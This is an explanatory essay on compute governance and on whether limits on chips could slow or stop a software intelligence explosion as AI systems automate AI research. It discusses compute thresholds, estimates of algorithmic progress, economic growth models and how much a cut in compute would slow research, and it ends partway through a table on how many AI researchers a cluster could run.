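# Experiment and inference compute as a means of governing AI research done by AI

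## Why chips might still matter when algorithms drive progress

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling computing power, or "compute". Researchers measure compute either as the number of arithmetic operations a job takes or as the capacity of the chips that do it. Governments have used this approach since the early 2020s, mostly through limits on chip exports and rules for models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

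Those measures took shape when humans did nearly all AI research, but AI systems now do part of it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports many credible claims over the past year that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, though it finds the size of the effect hard to determine. Algorithmic progress means using better methods to get the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. If AI systems can make such progress by themselves, control over chips may become less effective. But it may still work, because AI systems need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

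### What an AI company does with its chips

Training compute is the computing power a company uses for a full training run of a model it plans to deploy. For the most powerful systems, the main phase of that run occupies large data centres continuously for several months, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

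Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas, such as a change to the structure of a model's network, before committing to a training run of several months. They train a few small models with the change and a few without, at several sizes, and extrapolate the trend to full size. Small trials can be informative even at a tiny fraction of the full scale. OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

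Inference means running a trained model. When AI does AI research, inference compute runs the copies of a model that read the logs of failed trials, fix bugs and write the code for new trials. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But each copy may do less work than a human researcher. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

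The three uses draw on much the same chips, so they compete. And the big training run, the thing that existing thresholds measure, is not where most of the money goes: final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute, according to the headline of a March 2026 newsletter in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

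### Why governments chose chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the now-standard case for governing AI through compute. It argues that compute is easier to govern than AI's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms make them.

Clusters for leading AI models are detectable because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw tens of megawatts. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would consume more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Access to chips can also be restricted, because whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, and a chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption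 algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are also easy to count and to rate by operations per second, while there is no good unit for talent. A few companies also dominate the supply of chips. In 2024, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the design of data-centre graphics chips.

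Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties let a government see who is building powerful AI, shift resources between projects and enforce rules. They also acknowledged gaps. For example, finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarised the same work in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they point out that several of them worked at OpenAI and say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

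### How better algorithms erode a threshold

All of these measures apply to chips, so a government gains less from monitoring them as a given capability comes to require less compute. The effect is clearest with a threshold fixed in law, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore classes it as having systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

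Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, and the compute needed for that level of capability then falls threefold a year. A newcomer would need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to match the model after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is well under the threshold.

The law has two remedies. The European Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, whatever its compute, and it must amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements make that necessary. The recital behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also provides for the threshold to change over time. But both remedies depend on officials noticing that a capability now takes less compute, and much of the appeal of a compute threshold was that officials would not have to make that judgement.

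Estimates of how fast the compute requirement falls differ enough to matter here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running models at a given benchmark score. It uses only open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. This measures progress in running models, which may not match progress in training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates estimated capability to training compute and release date. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but its estimates for three model families range from onefold, meaning no progress, to fiftyfold.

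Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveyed the literature on algorithmic progress in February 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach each level of capability, and finds a faster fall of 16 to 60 times a year.

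Carried through the same example, the rates give very different lifetimes for the threshold:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute for the same capability after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | low end, Epoch AI | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3× | worked example above | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | central estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
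| 10× | best guess, Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 50× | high end, Epoch AI | 8.0 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The estimate in the bottom row is too uncertain to assume it will hold for three years in a row. All the estimates rest on little data, since companies often keep their training compute secret. They are also less independent than they look, because both MIRI and *The Price of Progress* took figures from Epoch AI. Ho also doubts that the estimates measure only improvements in algorithms. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data produced by a larger model. When a larger model produced the data, the model that needs less compute could not have existed without it.

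Part of what is counted as algorithmic progress may come from having more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs in small experiments and concluded that, at 10^16 operations, a decade of progress might have reduced the compute needed only twentyfold. An earlier estimate for the decade was 22,000-fold. The paper attributes most of the difference to improvements whose benefit grows with the compute used and which show little or no benefit in small tests. Its experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so its conclusions about larger scales rest on extrapolation.

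Chips can remain important even as a compute threshold becomes less effective. Sastry and colleagues distinguished a fixed level of capability, which takes less compute to reach every year, from the frontier, which keeps advancing. As long as extra compute increases capability, the most capable models will come from the few companies with the most chips, and governments can still regulate those companies. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A regulator who raises the threshold at the same rate can keep covering the leading developers but will no longer cover those behind them.

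### The software intelligence explosion

That defence assumes that the leaders need more chips to get further ahead, but Forethought describes a case in which they would not. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, they improve AI software, which yields more or cleverer AI researchers on the same chips, and these improve the software again, faster. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays fixed.

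The same work gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and the third doubling comes sooner still. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, they need three months, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. In that case, Forethought expects measures based on compute to go out of date quickly for the leading developers, because capability would grow rapidly without more chips.

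The main objection is that research uses compute too. In the toy example, a paper takes only time to produce. In a real company, most papers would report trial runs, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many of those can be done. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas work only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would plausibly have done little for one as small as GPT-2, and only scaling up could show that it worked.

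Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each trial needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more trials every year. AI researchers could also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and with so much labour available they could fix bugs beforehand, choose trials more carefully and stop each one once the result was clear. The GPT-4 precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because predicting how a settled method will behave at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new method will work at that size at all. More fundamentally, Forethought concedes that the historical record of fast software progress comes entirely from years in which compute was growing, so nobody has seen what happens when that growth stops. It still considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, while Ho leans the other way because he expects the shortage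 of compute to severely limit progress.

In economic terms, the disagreement is about whether research thinking and chips are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Consider a team that has twenty promising ideas but only enough chips to test one. If a month of hard thought reliably identifies the best idea, thinking has replaced nineteen trial runs, and a company with a million AI researchers can do very well with few chips. If thought can't identify the best idea, the researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas, and adding another million makes the wait longer. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. The balance can also shift as the number of researchers grows, because the first few trials that careful thought makes unnecessary are probably the easiest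 to avoid.

### Stopping and slowing

Chips can still matter even if AI labour can stand in for experiments, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips. In the version of the toy example that explodes, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and growth runs away after eight months in total. With half the chips from the start, half as many AI researchers write half as many papers, so every doubling takes twice as long and the runaway comes after sixteen months. Halving the chips does not prevent the acceleration, but it delays the runaway by eight months, even though experiments in this model need no compute.

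Conversely, even if experiments are indispensable, so that a fixed stock of chips prevents runaway progress, a small cut in chips may barely slow research. A company that loses a tenth of its chips will drop its least promising trials first.

A government that freezes the supply of chips and one that reduces it are relying on different facts, and evidence for one policy need not support the other. The case for a freeze depends on whether research done by AI would stop accelerating on its own if the stock of compute stayed fixed. The case for a reduction depends on how much that research would slow down if the government took compute away.

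## Economic models of research with a fixed stock of chips

The case for a freeze depends on the claim that a fixed stock of chips will break the loop in which AI systems doing research improve the software they run on. Economists modeled this kind of loop long before anyone applied the model to AI. Most writers on AI now start from the version Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

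### The growth model

Let S stand for software efficiency. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or do something equally useful such as running cleverer ones. Let R stand for research input, meaning all the effort that goes into better software at a given moment. Then:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here a is a constant that sets the units. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.25, software that is sixteen times better improves only half as fast for the same research input. The parallel-work exponent, λ, measures how much progress speeds up when a company multiplies its research input. It is usually below 1, because people or machines working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress about one and a half times as fast.

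If research input stays constant, the growth rate of software efficiency (S) falls as S rises. AI companies have so far avoided this slowdown by adding researchers and chips every year. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and experiments are left out of the model, research input would rise in proportion to S. The growth rate would then be proportional to S^(λ−β), so it would rise with S if λ is larger than β.

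The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the toy example of AI researchers writing papers, r is about 1.7 in the version where progress accelerated, because each doubling of efficiency took 1.5 times as many papers as the last. In the version where progress petered out, each doubling took three times as many, so r is about 0.6.

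### The ceiling

Experiments enter the model through R. The usual choice is a constant-elasticity function, which combines cognitive labour L (the thinking that AI researchers do) with experiment compute E:

R = [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w sets the relative importance of labour. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to labour, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of labour to chips by σ percent.

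Tom Davidson works through the consequences in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If L and E are both set to 1 at today's levels and given equal weights, R is also 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit. If E stays at 1, R then approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). This limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, when ρ is −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or a little under 6, when ρ is −0.4. Davidson treats R as the pace of software progress, so even an unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers could not push progress beyond 32 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2, or about 6 times if ρ is −0.4.

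Extra labour stops helping much well before the ceiling. With equal weights and fixed experiment compute, the formula gives these multiples of today's pace:

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
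| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

These figures may be too high. If the formula gives research input rather than the pace of progress, and a λ of 0.6 applies to all of that input, a 32-fold rise in R speeds up progress only eightfold.

The long-run outcome depends on whether σ is below, equal to or above 1. Below 1, research input has a ceiling and ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth can accelerate for a while but must eventually slow. At exactly 1, the formula reduces to a product, R = L^w × E^(1−w), which has no ceiling, and growth runs away if λ × w is greater than β. Above 1, AI researchers can do without experiments. As L grows, the compute term becomes negligible and R rises in proportion to L, so growth runs away if λ is greater than β, as in the model with no experiments.

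### Reasons to expect a high ceiling, or none

Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, used this model to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed a value of 0.7 from a study of US manufacturing and concluded that any acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson says he was told that estimates from across the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Attempts to measure σ inside AI companies have been inconclusive so far. Davidson thinks estimates borrowed from outside AI research are weak evidence.

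Some of his objections are statistical. Economists struggle to separate substitution from other changes in a factory. Their data also tend to come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the constant-elasticity formula over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. These objections are fair, but the formula could err in either direction. If the experiments that are easiest to replace with thought are replaced first, σ would fall as labour became more abundant, and the true ceiling would be lower than the formula implies.

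Davidson also notes that long-run estimates of σ are higher than short-run ones, and close to 1. Jones suggested in 2003 that firms struggle to use a sudden influx of workers at first, but over the years invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their own work in days or weeks. In the limiting case, he says, infinitely many of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so do without experiments.

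AI researchers also run on chips, which weakens the limiting case. Simulating a network by thinking about it would use far more compute than running it, and Davidson grants that nobody could do it in practice. The long-run evidence is also limited, because it comes from economies where the stock of machines kept growing while firms adapted. It doesn't show how far firms could have adapted if that stock had stayed fixed.

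Another objection is that the economic studies count workers and ignore how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. None of them has seen such a situation, and the best people at a company may owe part of their record to getting more chips than their colleagues. Also, if cleverness only counts as more labour in the model, it runs into the same ceiling as extra copies do. Clever researchers would get past that ceiling only if they learned more from each experiment, and whether they would is disputed.

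Davidson's most direct objection is to the idea that chips are the scarce input. Research needs experiments, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. If the number of experiments doubles whenever efficiency doubles, both inputs grow with S, so research input does too, and the ceiling disappears whatever the value of σ.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest training runs. If a useful experiment takes 1% of a company's chips, the company can run a hundred at a time, and better software doesn't change that number. Davidson replies that the same argument would have predicted a slowdown in algorithmic progress over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute in that period, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

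That is a good reply, but it doesn't settle the matter, because each increase in scale during the same ten years gave researchers somewhere new to look. Davidson himself made this point, with Daniel Eth, in an earlier report for Forethought. They suggested that researchers may have been picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale, and with a fixed stock of chips there would be no new scales. Progress may have continued despite the shortage of large experiments because the experiments researchers did run kept getting larger.

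Davidson also tests the economic estimates against intuition. If trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived at an AI company tomorrow, he finds it implausible that they could make progress at most ten times faster, and somewhat implausible that the limit would be thirty. Besides economising on trials, they could optimise every part of the system and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory offers few such opportunities, so its σ may be a poor guide to AI research. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

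Davidson admits that a sceptic could viably accept a low ceiling. His list also mixes one-off gains with repeatable ones. Eliminating bugs or stopping trials early might save most of the compute a company now spends on experiments, but only once. After that, the company still needs more experiments for each new idea, because ideas get harder to find. One-off savings can therefore make progress much faster without causing it to keep accelerating.

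Lastly, he argues that the formula assumes research is limited by its most constrained part, when there may be several separate routes to better AI and only one has to work. Prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or break a job into steps) need few large experiments, so AI researchers can work on those if they lack the chips to train new models. But in later work, Davidson and Thomas Houlden acknowledge that such improvements may face strong diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same.

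Together, the arguments make a σ of 0.7 look too low to rely on, but they do not show that σ is 1. Davidson reaches a similar position. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will, within a year, deliver gains equal to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He also suggests that the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 matters little in the early stages, when AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. The table above shows a threefold difference in pace at the upper end of that range.

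### Estimating r, and the time it takes to train

A high ceiling doesn't help if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. The best data came from image recognition, where Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, such as new capabilities, Eth and Davidson's best guess was roughly 1 to 4.

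All these estimates come from periods when compute was growing, so Eth and Davidson halved the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed chips. This adjustment, which they made by judgement rather than calculation, lowers the bottom of their best-guess range from about 1 to well below 1. Their result depends on it, though it has less data behind it than their other assumptions.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with r at 0.7, efficiency improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A freeze that prevented runaway growth could therefore still allow a year of very fast progress, starting from systems that can already do all of AI research.

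Training time also slows the loop if each new generation needs pretraining, the main phase of a full training run, which can take months. Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could cut a two-month run to twenty days and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

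This works as long as each training run can be shorter than the last without losing too much of the model's improvement. They accept that this may not be possible. An AI company might also rely more on improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as prompting, scaffolding and short rounds of further training.

### How large an explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden simulated the whole process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies cognitive labour by 900. They set σ to 1, hold the compute for experiments constant, and assume no pauses for humans to understand the results, test for safety or assess legal risk.

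The simulation needs an initial speed-up. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast. Faster thinking makes it 5.5 times as fast, a larger effect because one researcher who thinks faster duplicates nobody's work. The two effects multiply to about 15. Other methods, including small surveys of AI researchers, gave figures from 5 upwards. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

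One source for that range was *AI 2027*, a scenario with supporting forecasts from the AI Futures Project. Its model of AI takeoff speed treats experiment compute differently. According to Davidson and Houlden, the authors asked AI researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them, and the answer was about 40%. They also estimated the gain from each way that abundant AI labour could get more out of the same chips, such as smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute.

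The forecast speed-up was fivefold for an AI system that matches the best human programmers and 417-fold for one that also matches the best human researchers, with the same chips in both cases. The difference comes mainly from research judgement, so the forecast depends on how far good judgement can make up for missing experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, a 417-fold speed-up requires σ to be about 0.9 or higher.

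Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r is a chain of adjustments, and it shows how much depends on small choices:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also raises capability (×2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to exploit | 1.7 |
| Easier ideas used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

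The two corrections for fixed chips together cut r by more than half, and the final value of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold of 1. The factor of 2 in the second row is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would lower the final value to about 1.0. Davidson and Houlden allow for this kind of error by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

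They also assume that software efficiency has a limit, between a million and 10 quadrillion times its starting level, and that r declines steadily as software approaches that limit. They call their estimate of the limit especially uncertain.

In 57% of simulations, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. The figures for the same progress in four months were 41% and 12%. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to growing compute, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. Shortening training runs as progress sped up barely changed the results. When they let AI's contribution build up gradually before full automation, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, though they also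 used more favourable values for r and for the limit in that version.

Much of the 57% comes from the initial speed-up, since a company that starts eight times faster can cover three years of progress in one even if it gradually slows. The chance of a longer explosion depends more on r staying above 1, which depends heavily on σ. When σ is below 1, extra labour contributes less as it becomes abundant. If ρ is −0.1, which is inside Davidson's preferred range, and labour is multiplied by 900, the gain from a further 1% of labour falls from 0.5% of research input to about 0.34%, and r falls from 1.2 to about 0.8. Progress would start very fast and slow from the first doubling onwards.

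That calculation may overstate the effect of fixed chips, because the corrections in the table already account for some of it. It also leaves out Davidson's argument that experiments need less compute as software improves. But it shows that σ values of 0.9 and 1, which existing data cannot distinguish, lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

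### Measuring the loop in 2026

Because so much depends on the formula, one option is to avoid choosing one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody knows how human researchers, AI capability and experiment compute combine, and that it may be enough to measure how strongly each step of the self-improvement loop responds to the one before. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

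A shortage of any of five inputs could weaken the loop. Human labour could run short if AI systems can do only parts of the research, for example because they lack taste in choosing problems. Experiment compute could run short if AI capability is of little use without more trials. Inference compute limits how much work the AI researchers can do. Data and training compute affect a later step, where a company turns better algorithms into a more capable model. A loop that is strong enough today can stall if one of these inputs becomes scarce, and a freeze on chips would restrict experiment, inference and training compute at once.

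An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose AI systems are good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips but poor at designing new kinds of network. If that code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, they can at most double its speed. Further progress then depends on network design, which they are poor at. An appendix describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would then stop rising however good the AI researchers became.

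Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both growing threefold a year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From how scores have risen with training compute, they calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

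The best available figure is below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with its models, which works out to a 9% speed-up per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it is probably getting stronger.

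This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The paper uses an estimate of threefold a year, based on data up to 2023, but it also lists Anson Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold. With tenfold progress and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% a point, so the reported speed-up would exceed it.

Other considerations support the paper's reading. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate, and human work is only part of research effort, so speeding it up fourfold raises the total by less than fourfold. Research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. On balance the feedback probably still falls short, but nobody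 outside the companies can measure by how much.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The models so far assume that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this is implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. He divides research into many tasks and tracks progress in both capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion occurs only if both improve fast enough.

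Efficiency gains alone can raise research output only so far, because the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. Human labor then limits output much as scarce chips do. In this model, if humans must still do a share h of the tasks, research output can't exceed h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what humans could produce unaided, where σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, halving the human share raises this limit about sixfold. Capability gains alone are limited for a different reason: AI systems that can do more tasks have to spread the same chips over more work.

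To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, together with data on how long research tasks take people. He finds that capability has been improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency has been improving only just fast enough, at 1.07 times the required rate. When he varies all the inputs within the range of published evidence, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion.

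Whether an explosion occurs depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 2% for σ. An explosion occurred in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The baseline blends four very different estimates. The estimate based on falling prices for running models would put the efficiency ratio at about 1.4, while one that counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale would put it at about 0.1.

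Tadepalli's model includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute used for experiments, and he says a shortage of experiment compute could still prevent an explosion. His 49% therefore isn't evidence against the ceiling that Epoch AI's researchers described. Even with experiments left out, only about half of the combinations of inputs he tried led to an explosion.

Tadepalli suggests that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should target efficiency, because cutting the return on efficiency by about 6% from his baseline would be enough. Limits on chips don't directly reduce that return. The number of chips appears in neither of his two conditions, so in his model a smaller stock would mean fewer AI researchers and a later explosion, but would not affect whether one happens.

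## What a cut in compute does when the researchers run on chips

How much a cut in compute would delay an intelligence explosion depends on its leverage, meaning how much a cut of a given size slows AI research. Leverage should rise as AI systems take over the research, because a government that takes chips from a company would then reduce the number of researchers it has as well as the number of experiments it can run.

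### Before and after automation

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the effect in both cases in 2025. With the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, he expected algorithmic progress to go about half as fast. He assumed that the pace rises with the square root of compute, so the cut would slow progress by a factor of about 2.2. A survey of AI researchers by the *AI 2027* team implies an exponent of about 0.43 instead of 0.5, which gives a factor of 2.0.

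The survey figure can be read in two ways. With an exponent of 0.43, a company left with a tenth of its compute would keep 37% of its pace. Davidson and Houlden describe what seems to be the same survey answer as a slowdown of about 40%. If the researchers meant that progress would run at 40% of its usual pace, the exponent is 0.40, close to Greenblatt's figure. If they meant that it would run 40% slower, the exponent is 0.22, and a fivefold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of only 1.4.

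Once AI systems do all the research, Greenblatt expects a fivefold cut in compute to slow algorithmic progress about 3.5 times. The loss of experiments still accounts for a factor of 2.2. He gives research labour an exponent of 0.5 as well, but that exponent applies to how fast researchers think, and a cut reduces only the number of AI researchers. He considers ten times as many researchers less valuable than researchers who think ten times as fast, so he halves the exponent to 0.25, and the loss of researchers slows progress by a further factor of 1.5. The two factors multiply to 3.3.

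He rounded up to 3.5 because he expects experiments to matter more after automation, and because a shortage of chips might also slow each AI researcher somewhat. The slowdown would be smaller if data from outside the company were the real limit on progress. He doubts this would change much, since a company with more chips can also serve more users and run more AI systems to gather data. Apart from the survey, all these exponents are one researcher's judgement.

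### Why the elasticity of substitution drops out

A short derivation gives nearly the same answer and shows what it depends on. It is arithmetic under stated assumptions and uses no data on AI companies. Suppose that humans contribute nothing, that AI researchers and experiments share one stock of chips, and that research input has constant returns to scale, so that doubling both of its components doubles it. The constant-elasticity formula has that last property at every value of σ. If a company loses chips by a factor of k and divides the rest in the same proportions, then:

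- AI labour falls from L to L/k, and experiment compute from E to E/k
- research input therefore falls from R to R/k
- the pace of progress, which varies with R^λ, falls by a factor of k^λ

The elasticity of substitution matters only when the ratio of labour to experiments changes, and this cut leaves the ratio unchanged. The company can't reduce the loss by splitting its chips differently between the two, because under constant returns the best split doesn't depend on the number of chips. The cut also lowers any limit on progress. In Forethought's example, where fixed experiment compute limits progress to about 30 times today's pace, a fivefold cut would lower the limit to about 6 times.

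For research done by AI, the exponent is λ. When λ is about 0.78, a fivefold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 3.5. The table shows the slowdown for this and other values of λ.

| Who does the research | Exponent on compute | Half the chips left | A fifth left | A tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, *AI 2027* survey | 0.43 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Humans, Greenblatt | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
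| AI, much overlap | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| AI, fitted to Greenblatt's estimate | 0.78 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| AI, no overlap | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

So after a fivefold cut in compute, algorithmic progress that would have taken a year takes about two years if humans do the research and about three and a half if AI does.

The derivation applies the penalty for overlap to all research input, whereas Greenblatt applies it only to AI labour. In his version, the effect of a cut again depends on σ. If experiments are very hard to replace, they alone determine the rate of progress, and a fivefold cut slows it fivefold. If AI labour can fully replace experiments, only the number of researchers matters, and the same cut slows progress by a factor of about 2.2. A low σ, the condition under which a freeze stops runaway growth, therefore also makes a cut slow progress more.

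Some published estimates of λ are far higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40. At that value, doubling research effort more than doubles progress, and a fivefold cut slows it 9.5 times. This is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating some of each other's work. The underlying study measured effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Those people had more compute every year, so some of the gains attributed to them may have come from chips.

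### How many AI researchers a cluster can run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI runs its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips and produces about 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. That is about 40 million tokens per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s running only AI researchers would produce about 790 billion tokens a day.

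The output figure blends two calculations. One starts from the hardware, with chips doing useful work at 5–30% of their maximum rate and GPT-5 needing 100 to 600 billion operations per token. The other starts from the number of messages ChatGPT users send. The harder step is to decide how many tokens equal a day's work by a human:

| What counts as one human working day | Tokens | Workers on 20,000 H100s |
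|---|---|---|
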